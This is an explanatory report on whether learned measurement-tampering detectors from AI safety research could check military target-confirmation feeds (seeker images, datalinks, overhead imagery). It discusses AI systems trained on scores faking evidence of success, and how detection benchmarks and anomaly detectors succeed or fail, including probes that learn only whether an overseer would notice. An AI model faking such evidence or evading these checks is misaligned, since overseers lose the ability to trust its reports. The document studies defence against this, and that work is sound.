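# Multi-sensor tampering detection applied to target-confirmation feeds

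## What are target-confirmation feeds, and what would it mean to tamper with them?

A target-confirmation feed is the sensor data and messages that a military uses to decide whether a target is the intended one, or whether a strike had its intended effect. Much of that evidence arrives through three channels. The seeker is the sensor in a weapon that finds and tracks the target. The datalink is the radio link that carries images, status reports and commands between the weapon and its operators. Overhead imagery is pictures from satellites, aircraft or drones other than the weapon.

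Measurement tampering means altering several measurements so that they show an outcome that never happened. The term comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a capable AI system might learn to fake the evidence of success instead of succeeding. They have trained classifiers, called learned tampering detectors, to distinguish real success from faked success, mainly with language models. Nobody has published a test of such a detector on targeting data. Any judgment about how one would perform has to start with what each channel of the feeds shows, how late and how precisely it shows it, and who controls it.

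### Before impact: is this the intended target?

Confirmation begins long before launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2018) joint targeting doctrine groups the characteristics of a target under five headings: physical, functional, cognitive and control, environmental, and temporal. Analysts use these to find and identify a target, and later to assess the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the sequence at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, together with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Weapons specialists, lawyers and planners then work from that database. People have usually decided what the target is by the time a missile is in the air, so the sensors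 in flight can only check whether the scene ahead matches what the planners stored.

That check is brief for the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), an American cruise missile. According to Dyess Air Force Base's *AGM-158 Joint Air to Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)*, the missile navigates by satellite positioning and inertial sensors until the final phase, and its infrared seeker switches on about eight seconds before impact. The seeker takes five pictures a second, which leaves the target-matching software only about 10 to 15 good ones after the seeker stabilizes. Each picture is 256 pixels square. If the stated 12-degree view spans the whole picture, one pixel covers roughly 0.8 meters from a kilometer away. That is enough to pick out a building and a point on its roof, but not to show who is inside or what they use the building for. The seeker and the matching software are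 both on board the missile.

Many weapons sense even less. *Network-enabled Precision Guided Munitions* (Koudelka, 2005) compares the two most common guidance methods of the time. A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates that the crew entered before release, regardless of what is there. A laser-guided bomb has a seeker that follows a spot of laser light, which an aircraft or a soldier on the ground holds on the target. With both types, the evidence that this is the right target comes from outside the weapon, so reaching the coordinates or the laser spot does not confirm the target's identity.

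### What the seeker and the datalink can show

A seeker's view usually ends at impact, because the impact destroys the seeker. The trade publication Defense Update notes that the JASSM, SLAM-ER and SPICE can send pictures of the target until they strike it, but that these pictures don't show its condition afterwards. It mentions a more advanced concept in which the bomb releases a small package with a sensor and datalink just before it hits, which could capture the damage that the weapon's own camera cannot.

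This limits what a weapon can report about itself. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) lists three basic questions about any bomb: did it hit the desired point, did it detonate with full force, and did its fuze work as intended? A last picture in which the aim point fills the frame largely answers the first question. It can't answer the other two, because the fuze has not yet functioned and the bomb has not yet detonated. Koudelka writes of networked weapons that would send "bomb impact assessment prior to warhead detonation", which is strictly a forecast.

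The datalink carries such reports back to operators. *Flight demonstrations set stage for Weapon Data Network* (Hansen, 2006) describes a series of flight demonstrations in which the American military tried out a common set of messages for communicating with weapons after release. Controllers could send a weapon new target information, assign it a different target or call off the attack. The weapon could return its status and an indication of a hit, as text or video. Testers made more than 140 runs over 12 missions, with simulated releases. Operators therefore control the messages sent to the weapon, while its software determines the replies. A text hit report is further from the raw evidence than a video because it gives the onboard software's conclusion.

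A test of the Tomahawk cruise missile shows how easily one source can look like two. Raytheon (2015), the missile's maker, announced that a Tomahawk launched from a destroyer had photographed a site with its onboard camera to indicate battle damage. The missile then sent the picture to fleet headquarters over its own two-way satellite link and circled while awaiting instructions. Controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on San Nicolas Island, off southern California, and it dived on it. Computers simulated the rest of the salvo, and the damage imagery was also simulated, according to Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk*. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a US Navy page, lists loitering, redirection in flight and damage information from the onboard camera as standard features of the Block IV missile, in service since 2004.

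An officer in Bahrain who receives that picture has a camera image and a datalink message that agree. They would also agree if the camera had photographed the wrong site, because the message is a copy of the image. Suppose a channel wrongly shows success in one out of ten failed strikes. Two channels with unrelated errors would both be wrong in one out of a hundred, but a channel and its copy would both be wrong in one out of ten. The copy shows that the radio worked but adds no evidence about the target.

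More encouragingly, a Tomahawk circling over a site can photograph damage from an earlier weapon, which no weapon can do for its own strike. The picture then comes from a different weapon than the one being assessed, although the two may share a design and software.

### Overhead imagery

Satellites, aircraft and drones can record images of the target after the explosion and do not depend on the weapon to transmit them. Overhead imagery is therefore the most valuable of the three channels for a learned detector or a human analyst, though it also has limits.

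In *Future Combat Assessment*, an Air War College paper, Whidden (2000) found that damage assessment relied almost entirely on traditional photographs, which can't be taken at night or through bad weather. Radar and infrared images can, but they show less detail. Radar satellites have since improved, and Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, an analysis of damage assessment published after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, reports that they can detect subtle changes in terrain through cloud. Damage to hardened and buried targets remains difficult to assess from any kind of image. Whidden writes that in the 1991 Gulf War, bombs pierced aircraft shelters and exploded inside, and the images afterwards showed a hole and perhaps some debris or a blast mark near an opening. A weapon that detonates deep underground leaves even less visible evidence.

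Delay varies with the platform. A drone already overhead can film a strike live, while satellite confirmation requires waiting for a satellite to pass over and then for an analyst to examine the image. According to Just Security, confirming that the right building was hit, or whether an underground facility survived, takes weeks more often than hours.

Whoever directs the collection controls this channel. In Whidden's account of American practice, a regional commander may operate the aircraft while national authorities keep the power to decide what the aircraft photograph. Commercial satellites seem to offer a check from outside the military, which proved fragile in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported in March that both major American satellite firms, Planet and Vantor,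 were delaying or blocking pictures of the Middle East, with a two-week delay at Planet. By April, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, and Planet had agreed. Planet had said the earlier delay was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies. Customers who wanted to check a strike for themselves lost images that came from neither the weapon nor its operators.

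Cockpit video, another source of confirmation, is becoming less available. For years the aircraft that dropped a bomb also filmed it landing, and Whidden judged that this video was generally good for answering the three questions about hit, detonation and fuze. Weapons that fly on alone after release give the aircraft no reason to stay and film the impact. As these weapons spread, confirmation depends more on overhead imagery and on data the weapon itself sends back.

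### After impact: from a hit to a damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is the estimate of what a strike did to its target. The U.S. Air Force guide divides it into three parts. Physical damage is the visible or inferred destruction of the target itself. Functional damage is the loss of the target's ability to do its job, including the time the enemy would need to restore it. Target-system damage is the effect on the larger network the target belongs to. In the guide's example, an attack on a headquarters causes structural damage to 40 percent of the west wing. The wing housed communications equipment, so command and control from the building stops. Subordinate commanders in the forward area then have to use slower and more vulnerable ways of communicating.

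Each step in that example depends on the one before. Analysts infer functional damage largely from physical damage, then combine many functional damage estimates into one for the whole system. A false report of a hit can therefore lead to a false belief about an entire air defense network. Evidence of function that doesn't come from images gives some protection. In Whidden's example, if a radio tower stops transmitting at the moment the weapon explodes, the strike very probably worked.

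Under the guide, the unit that carried out the attack makes the first estimate of physical damage and may recommend another strike at once. Its report then goes to a separate assessment cell, which adds information from intercepted signals, human sources and imagery. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expressed the same principle after the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. He said "By design, we don't grade our own homework" and left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies (ABC News, 2025).

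Caine did vouch that crews had loaded the weapons properly and released them within limits, and that the weapons had flown to their aim points and exploded. His statements concern the weapons, not the damage to the Fordow facility, which lay inside a mountain. In CNN's *Pentagon Press Briefing; News on Iran Strikes* (2025), a transcript of the same event, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth conceded that nobody was under the mountain to assess it, but insisted that the mission had succeeded. CNN's sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced a first, low-confidence analysis 24 hours after the attack and that a final one could take days or weeks. According to Just Security, the leaked summary of that first analysis described the most heavily fortified sites as structurally intact, whereas the director of the CIA said days later that the strikes had severely damaged the nuclear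 program. A complete set of good reports about the munitions was compatible with either assessment.

### How the Maven Smart System assesses strikes

The American military now brings much of this evidence together in the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir that shows feeds from many sensors and databases on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has grown significantly since. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a box. In the same interface, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order the strike and then watch its effects through surveillance feeds. According to Defense One, Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them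 and assessing strike damage.

Once a target has been attacked, Maven can also review the damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A full assessment that takes days or weeks cannot keep up with that rate, so decisions about what to strike next must often rely on early evidence: the hit report, the last picture, and the first overhead view. A false confirmation at that stage can remove a target that still functions from the list.

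Maven is a decision aid. According to Defense One, Defense Department policy still requires people to select every target. But the same arrangement of channels could supply the score for a system that selects and attacks targets on its own.

### Three causes of a false confirmation

False confirmations usually come from honest error. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Just Security, Central Command used pilot reports and its own operational figures to estimate that air power had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armored divisions. CIA analysts using satellite images found far less damage, and ground forces later encountered many working tanks. In 2003, American commanders believed a missile had killed the Iraqi official Ali Hassan al-Majid, but he was captured alive months later.

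Misidentifying a target can be worse, because every later channel may be accurate. On February 28, 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to an adjacent military base but had been fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change, according to a preliminary investigation cited by Defense One. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and press accounts, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. A missile that reaches the building on its target list produces a good final picture and a true report of a hit, neither of which would have revealed the mistake.

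Enemy deception alters the scene instead of the sensors. Whidden warned that American forces were liable to assess damage that did not exist when an adversary created false signatures that matched what was expected. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and gun-camera footage seemed to support them. Just Security reports that a ground team later confirmed 93 hit and only 26 completely destroyed. Serbian forces had used decoys and moved equipment at night, though pilots also made honest mistakes because of the height at which they flew. A good decoy can fool both a seeker and a satellite, so two independent channels can produce the same false confirmation.

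A weapon would tamper with the feed by acting on its channels. This is a concern because reinforcement learning scores a system's behavior and makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future. If the score depends on confirmed strikes, then destroying the right target raises it, and so does anything else that produces the confirmation. A missile is destroyed when it strikes, but the next missile carries whatever version of the control software the scores have shaped. A reusable drone or a program that directs many weapons could be trained on its results directly. Ukraine already gives its drone units points for hits verified on video, but those points go to people.

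The software could come to tamper with the feed without malice, and perhaps without falsifying a picture. A weapon that affects what evidence exists, for instance by where it points its camera, already has some influence over the verdict. The line between poor reporting and tampering is partly a matter of definition. Tampering differs from honest error in that training has favored the false report because it scored well, so the mistakes would lean toward reporting success and would tend to occur where the checks are weakest.

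This remains a projected risk. No weapon is publicly known to have altered its own confirmation of a strike, and none of the weapons described above is publicly known to learn from a score for confirmed hits. But they already have the other feature that creates the risk, since the machine that makes the attack also supplies the seeker's picture and the message reporting the attack.

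## How do detectors built on several measurements work, and how well do they do?

When a confirmation feed has several channels, the standard check is a residual test, which raises an alarm when the channels differ by more than their normal errors explain. The test needs no training data, only an estimate of each channel's error. Researchers designed learned tampering detectors for a harder case, in which every channel reports success and an overseer has to work out whether actual success is the reason they agree.

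### The residual test

Suppose three channels each estimate how far from its aim point a weapon landed. Each has a standard error of 2 meters, meaning that its readings typically miss the true distance by about that much, and the errors are unrelated. The test first takes a weighted mean of the readings, in which precise channels count for more. Each channel's weight is one divided by its error variance, the square of its standard error. The test then measures how far the readings lie from that mean:

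T = the sum, over all channels, of (reading − weighted mean)² ÷ error variance

Readings of 19, 20 and 21 meters have a mean of 20. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and each error variance is 4, so T is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the datalink report instead gives 5 meters while the other two channels give 20, the mean falls to 15, the squared differences are 100, 25 and 25, and T is 150 ÷ 4, or 37.5.

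Whether a value of T is alarming depends on how often untampered channels would produce it. If the errors follow a bell curve, T for three channels exceeds a value t with probability e^(−t/2). Untampered channels would therefore differ at least as much as 19, 20 and 21 do about 78 percent of the time. Setting the alarm level at 9.21 would give one false alarm in a hundred untampered cases. T would reach 37.5 in about one untampered case in 140 million.

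The alarm level also determines what the test misses. If two channels agree exactly, the third must differ from them by more than 7.4 meters to exceed the alarm level of 9.21. Accepting five false alarms in a hundred reduces that distance to 6.0 meters, and accepting only one in a thousand increases it to 9.1 meters. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) shows the same trade-off for computer-controlled machinery, where a higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

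Arms control researchers use a similar statistic to look for tampering with radiation detectors. The method in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) runs a detector under varied settings and compares the results with a reference set. Because radioactive decay is random, even an untouched detector rarely gives the same result twice, so the method scales each difference by the variance expected in both measurements. False alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. At 340 strikes a day, the pace of the American campaign in Iran, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms daily even if no channel had been tampered with.

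That estimate assumes that the error figures are right. If smoke or a poor viewing angle doubled every channel's true standard error to 4 meters in the three-channel example, and nobody adjusted the test, untampered readings would exceed 9.21 in 32 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) extends the method to comparisons between separate detectors. In a trial with three detectors, it detected a representative tampering attempt despite the normal differences between them. But differences in the surroundings and accidental damage can also raise the statistic.

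The statistic can also be suspiciously low. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, a value far below the expected one means that two records are more alike than random noise should allow. If this happens over many strikes, it could show that one channel is copying another.

A residual test measures how well readings agree, which is only indirect evidence that they are correct. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a study of sensors that track pedestrian traffic, found that detectors that relied only on statistical irregularities became much less effective when the altered sensors agreed with each other. A detector needs information besides the readings to judge a feed in which they all agree.

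### The diamond and the cameras

That information could come from inside an AI model that predicts the readings, an idea proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a machine learning system that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The owner sees only the predicted picture and wants to know which case it is.

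A model that correctly predicts the picture after a theft probably represents the theft somewhere in its calculations, because the theft affects what the cameras record. Researchers call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. If ELK worked for a strike, an overseer could find out what the model had computed about the target itself, instead of relying on the predicted hit report and picture.

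### A benchmark for faked success

The first experiments on this problem came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for comparing detectors. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and the true answer, which is not used to train the detector.

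The examples are divided into a trusted set and an untrusted set. Cases in the trusted set are simple enough for people to be sure that no tampering took place, so the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set contains a wider range of harder cases, where the measurements may be wrong and nobody knows which ones. If every measurement indicates success, the example is a real positive when success occurred and a fake positive when it did not. For a strike, the measurements might be whether the seeker's last picture shows the aim point, whether the datalink reports a hit and whether an overhead image shows damage.

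Roger and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text, including the incorrect ones. The task is to turn this predictor into a detector that separates real from fake positives. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank fake positives above real ones.

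| Dataset | What counts as success | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives in training | AUROC for predicting measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a program runs | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | 8% | 0.93–0.97 |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | An auditor's findings from a website, a phone call and transaction records | 3,825 | 13% | 0.91–0.92 |
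| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% | 0.75–0.84 |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.77–0.80 |

The diamond dataset turns ARC's thought experiment into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and code labeled "protector" and "robber" acts on it in turn. In one fake positive, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and changes how the vault reports its shine and contents. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only the easy templates.

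The stories come closest to the problem of judging an AI's plan. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote them, predicted what an auditor would find, and judged whether the AI would really meet its target. Some of the fictional AIs plan to earn the money, and others plan to forge a bank website and transaction records. To stop detectors from relying on suspicious words, the dataset includes AIs that make real profits by hacking or forgery. It also includes outsiders who try to make a successful AI look like a failure. The trusted stories are all in very simple English. The paper's description of the dataset gives 3,825 training examples, but its table of training settings gives 2,544.

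In the text properties dataset, a language model rewrites a passage according to a list of conditions, and the detector must determine whether the passage met the last condition. Meeting that condition adds joy, predictions and a film reference to the passage, but other conditions can trigger similar changes. Roger and colleagues themselves call this task very artificial and convoluted.

The function correctness dataset is closer to ordinary software work. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer. Nothing in this dataset interferes with a test, so its fake positives resemble ordinary mistakes more than tampering.

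In all four datasets, people or language models constructed the fakes in advance, and no AI was trying to get past the detector.

### Why faked agreement might be detectable

Extracting arbitrary knowledge from a model may be impossible. Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering could be easier because real and faked success differ in two ways, though they call this view speculative.

The first hope is that failed tampering leaves traces. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras in a vault, the two videos contradict each other. If it carries out an honest plan badly and the diamond disappears, both cameras show an empty vault. Partial failure therefore tends to make the measurements disagree when the plan was to tamper, and agree that something went wrong when the plan was honest. Fully successful tampering leaves no such disagreement, but a model that predicts the measurements may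 still have computed that the attempt could visibly fail, and a detector could look for that computation.

This argument has two gaps. Some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail. The argument also gives no way to distinguish an AI successfully protecting the sensors against someone else's tampering from that tampering succeeding, since both could leave traces. The second gap matters for weapons because an enemy also tries to mislead the sensors. A strike on the right target may involve decoys or smoke and so resemble tampering.

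The second hope concerns why the measurements agree. A diamond in the vault makes every measurement positive, but if it is gone, something else has to make each one positive. Roger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary robot, Rob, that understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob traces how the predictor arrived at the first measurement and then tries to deduce the others. On a real positive, Rob finds the familiar step where the predictor infers that the diamond is present, and concludes that the other measurements will be positive too. If the positive is fake, Rob doesn't recognize the steps and can't tell what the other measurements will be.

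Rob's method looks for a step shared by all the measurements, so it works only if the predictor computes "the diamond is there" once and uses the result for all of them, rather than working out each one separately. Both hopes also require measurements with enough detail. A single yes-or-no reading doesn't have enough, but one video can, because its many parts have to fit together. A text message reporting a hit would give such a detector far less detail than the seeker's pictures.

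### Four ways to build the detector

The four main techniques all start from the model trained to predict measurements. The model turns each example into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed about the text. Three leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results.

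Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples, where nobody tampered, from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, where something like tampering probably occurred. It discards all other data, including every untrusted example in which the measurements agree. The probe then scores the untrusted examples in which every measurement indicates success, where a residual test would find nothing wrong. This can work only if complete tampering looks like partial tampering inside the model. In a weapon version, the probe would learn from strikes where the datalink reported a hit but the overhead image showed an intact building, and would then score strikes where both indicated success.

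Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples in which all measurements are positive, so it doesn't use disagreement between measurements. The untrusted group mixes real and fake successes, and the training labels don't distinguish them. The technique relies on fakes differing more from the trusted examples than real successes do, so that the probe gives fakes a higher probability of being untrusted.

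Probing after concept erasure deals with an ambiguity in the trusted set. There, "every measurement is positive" and "success occurred" always have the same answer, so a probe trained on trusted examples could learn either. The technique therefore removes the first answer from the embeddings before training:

1. Average the embeddings of untrusted examples in which all measurements are positive, and separately average those in which at least one is negative.
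2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, d, along which the model encodes whether all the measurements are positive.
3. Remove from every embedding its component along d. If an embedding were just the pair (3, 4) and d pointed along the first axis, the embedding would become (0, 4).
4. Train a probe on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are positive, using what remains.

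A simple probe can no longer read the measurements directly, so it may have to rely on whether success occurred. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) treats the same ambiguity as a general machine learning problem. If a misleading clue matches the truth in every labeled example, the labels can't determine which of the two a network should learn. Daniels and colleagues propose training the network to learn a set of concepts.

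Exclusion fine-tuning builds on the second hope and retrains the whole model. The model still predicts each measurement on all examples. It also predicts an overall verdict on whether every measurement is positive, but it isn't trained on that verdict for untrusted examples where all the measurements are positive. Only in those examples could fakes teach it to count signs of tampering toward a positive verdict. Ideally, the verdict then depends only on the model's internal estimate of success. One sentence in the paper describes excluding untrusted negatives instead, but the formula and the appendix both exclude the positives, which fits the purpose.

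### Results on the four datasets

The techniques did best on the diamond dataset. Probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Concept erasure averaged higher than exclusion fine-tuning but varied more between versions of the dataset. All four beat the simple baselines of fine-tuning a model on the trusted set alone or on the unmodified measurements.

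Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how good these scores are, so their stronger claims are not safe to rely on. They trained a probe on the true answers to serve as an upper limit for comparison. In their results section, they write that no technique came close to it on the diamond dataset, but their summary table lists four that did, and in their discussion they write that some techniques almost matched it. They make the same claim about the stories in the discussion, although both the results section and the table report that every technique fell well short.

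An AUROC of 0.93 means that a random fake outranks a random real success about 7 times in 100. An overseer also has to choose a score below which to reject a success report. Roger and colleagues did this without true labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for the fakes and one for the real successes, and aiming to let 5 percent of fakes through. The two best techniques let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent, but they also reject some real successes. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 5 percent of fakes would reject about a third of the real successes, which for strikes would mean sending many real hits back for review.

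In checks on the diamond dataset, the techniques did about as well on programs containing kinds of action that were absent from training. Replacing the Python keywords with arbitrary letters made little difference, which suggests that the detectors did not depend on the model's prior knowledge of code. Two of the techniques, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing, also stayed accurate when the proportion of fakes varied widely.

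Roger and colleagues excluded from the diamond test's evaluation set all programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These programs made up half of the generated data. The weapon equivalent is a missile that hits its target but whose report would have indicated a hit even if it had missed. A detector of missed targets should pass that strike, while a detector of unreliable reports should flag it. Without such cases, the diamond scores don't show which kind of detector a technique produced.

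On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines either failed or ranked the examples in reverse. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, because what they learned from simple, safe cases led them to rank the fakes above the genuine examples.

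The best technique broke down on a variant of the stories in which Roger and colleagues added a passage to each one stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They concluded that the probe could learn whether an overseer would notice tampering instead of whether any had occurred. Such a probe would miss tampering that succeeds completely, which is when a detector matters most. Training a whole model from scratch on the same contrast worked much better, scoring 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions, but it did worse than a probe on the diamond and text properties datasets.

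The techniques did poorly on the remaining two datasets. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing beat chance and the baselines but fell short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines. The models were poor at predicting test results and recognizing correct programs even when trained on the true answers, so there was little knowledge to extract.

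This pattern fits the two hopes. Roger and colleagues judge that failed tampering leaves traces in the diamond programs and the stories, and that measurements agree for different reasons in real and fake cases. In the other two datasets, failed tampering leaves no traces because measurements often disagree by chance even without tampering. But those datasets also have the least accurate predictors, and four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. If the lack of traces explains the weaker results, that is discouraging for feeds whose channels often disagree for ordinary reasons.

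These results are from 2023, and the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A larger model would predict the measurements better and so might contain more information to extract. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that asking a capable chatbot whether success occurred would also have solved some of the datasets, since GPT-4's answers supplied the labels for the stories. They avoided this because a model that learned from human writing may answer with what people would believe, which doesn't help when the evidence would fool people.

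### Flagging success that happens for unusual reasons

ARC's proposed solution, mechanistic anomaly detection, is broader than any of these techniques. It would flag a model's output when the model produced it for unusual reasons, even if the input and output look ordinary. In trusted cases, the model predicts a diamond on camera because light reflects off a stable object, so the picture stays the same from frame to frame. An overseer would first find this explanation, then check whether it still accounts for the prediction on a new input. If a robber swaps in a perfect replica between two frames, the picture is unchanged, but the explanation fails because the object is no longer the same one.

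ARC gives a smaller example that resembles a feed with two channels. In the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two distant sensors each report whether one cell is on. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed both. Later, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings would be identical, so a detector could distinguish the two cases only by how the model arrives at those readings. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" when it published the proposal, so experiments have used statistical substitutes for one.

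EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran some of these experiments on "quirky" language models. It trained models to answer questions accurately when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and by an unreliable rule of thumb when the name was Bob. The detectors were trained only on easy Alice questions and then tested on detecting Bob's behavior on hard ones. In the first version, published in December 2023, the average AUROC was 0.95. But a detector could do well just by detecting which name was in the prompt. When EleutherAI replaced the two names with groups of names and tested on names the detectors had not been trained on, some of the tasks became much harder.

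Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on this harder version with two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One typical detector computes a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal numbers for an example lie from their average on trusted examples, allowing for how much they normally vary. This is similar in form to the residual test but uses internal numbers instead of sensor readings. Other detectors estimate how the model's answer would change if parts of its calculation were replaced.

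No detector worked across all models and tasks. The results below are the detectors' average AUROCs on four of the ten tasks, with the best score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

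Some failures on other tasks occurred because Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn to do so on the city and sentiment questions, but the detectors still did poorly. In the city questions, all of the normal examples used for training had the answer "true" and none of those used for testing did. This imbalance can't fully explain the poor results, since one detector reached 0.99 on the same questions with Mistral. An overseer who had validated a detector on Mistral would have had no warning that it would do little better than guessing on Llama.

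Some detectors learned only from trusted examples, which corresponds to catching a problem the first time it occurs. Others could also use the unlabeled test examples, as an investigator could after collecting many doubtful cases. Averaged over the tasks, the best detector of the first kind scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the best of the second kind scored 0.94 and 0.79. If these results carried over to weapons, faked confirmations would be harder to catch at the start of a campaign than after investigators had collected many doubtful cases.

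Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on the model's internal numbers nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. A second detector of this kind therefore adds little evidence, just as a datalink message adds little if it repeats the seeker's picture. Detectors based on replacing parts of the calculation were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply merging the two types did not improve detection.

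Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. Their evidence is only indirectly relevant to tampering, because the quirky models followed a faulty rule and did not falsify any measurements. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

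Most of this work concerns text, whereas a seeker and a satellite produce images. EleutherAI ran one exploratory experiment on image classifiers, using pictures subtly altered to cause a wrong answer. A Mahalanobis detector identified the altered pictures with an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance with one trained to resist such alterations.

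## Could such a detector be trained for target-confirmation feeds?

The learned detectors worked on some datasets and failed on others, and nobody can yet predict which. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges that they have no precise definition of measurement tampering that would settle whether a dataset has the structure their techniques need. For strike data, the best substitute is to check each condition the techniques rely on: a trusted set, measurements that the outcome causes, a model that predicts those measurements well, examples of partial tampering, and only one possible tamperer.

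### Strikes with known outcomes

The trusted set shows the detector what success and failure look like when nobody interferes. In the diamond dataset, it contains 5,000 programs, half of which end with the diamond gone. The stories dataset has only about 420 trusted examples.

A test range can supply such cases. The staff know what targets they built, can inspect them in person after the strike, and can arrange misses and unexploded warheads on purpose. But live tests are rare, and simulated releases, as in the American datalink demonstrations, leave no damaged target to photograph.

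A test range also differs from a battlefield. The terrain is familiar, testers can wait for good weather, and there is no jamming or decoy unless they arrange it. They can only arrange kinds they already know about.

In one of the benchmark's side experiments, Roger and colleagues made an easier version of the stories dataset, and the results suggest how much such differences could matter. They counted a story as trusted if it contained no words from a list of suspicious ones, such as "hack" and "fake", which made the trusted set much more varied. The AIs that earned real profits mostly did so in ways that did not sound like tampering, and no outsiders interfered. Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing both solved this version completely, as far as the researchers could measure. The researchers made all the changes at once, so the result can't show which one helped most.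 In war, all of these conditions are reversed. The trusted strikes come from an unusual setting, successful strikes often look suspicious because of smoke and broken radio links, and the enemy interferes.

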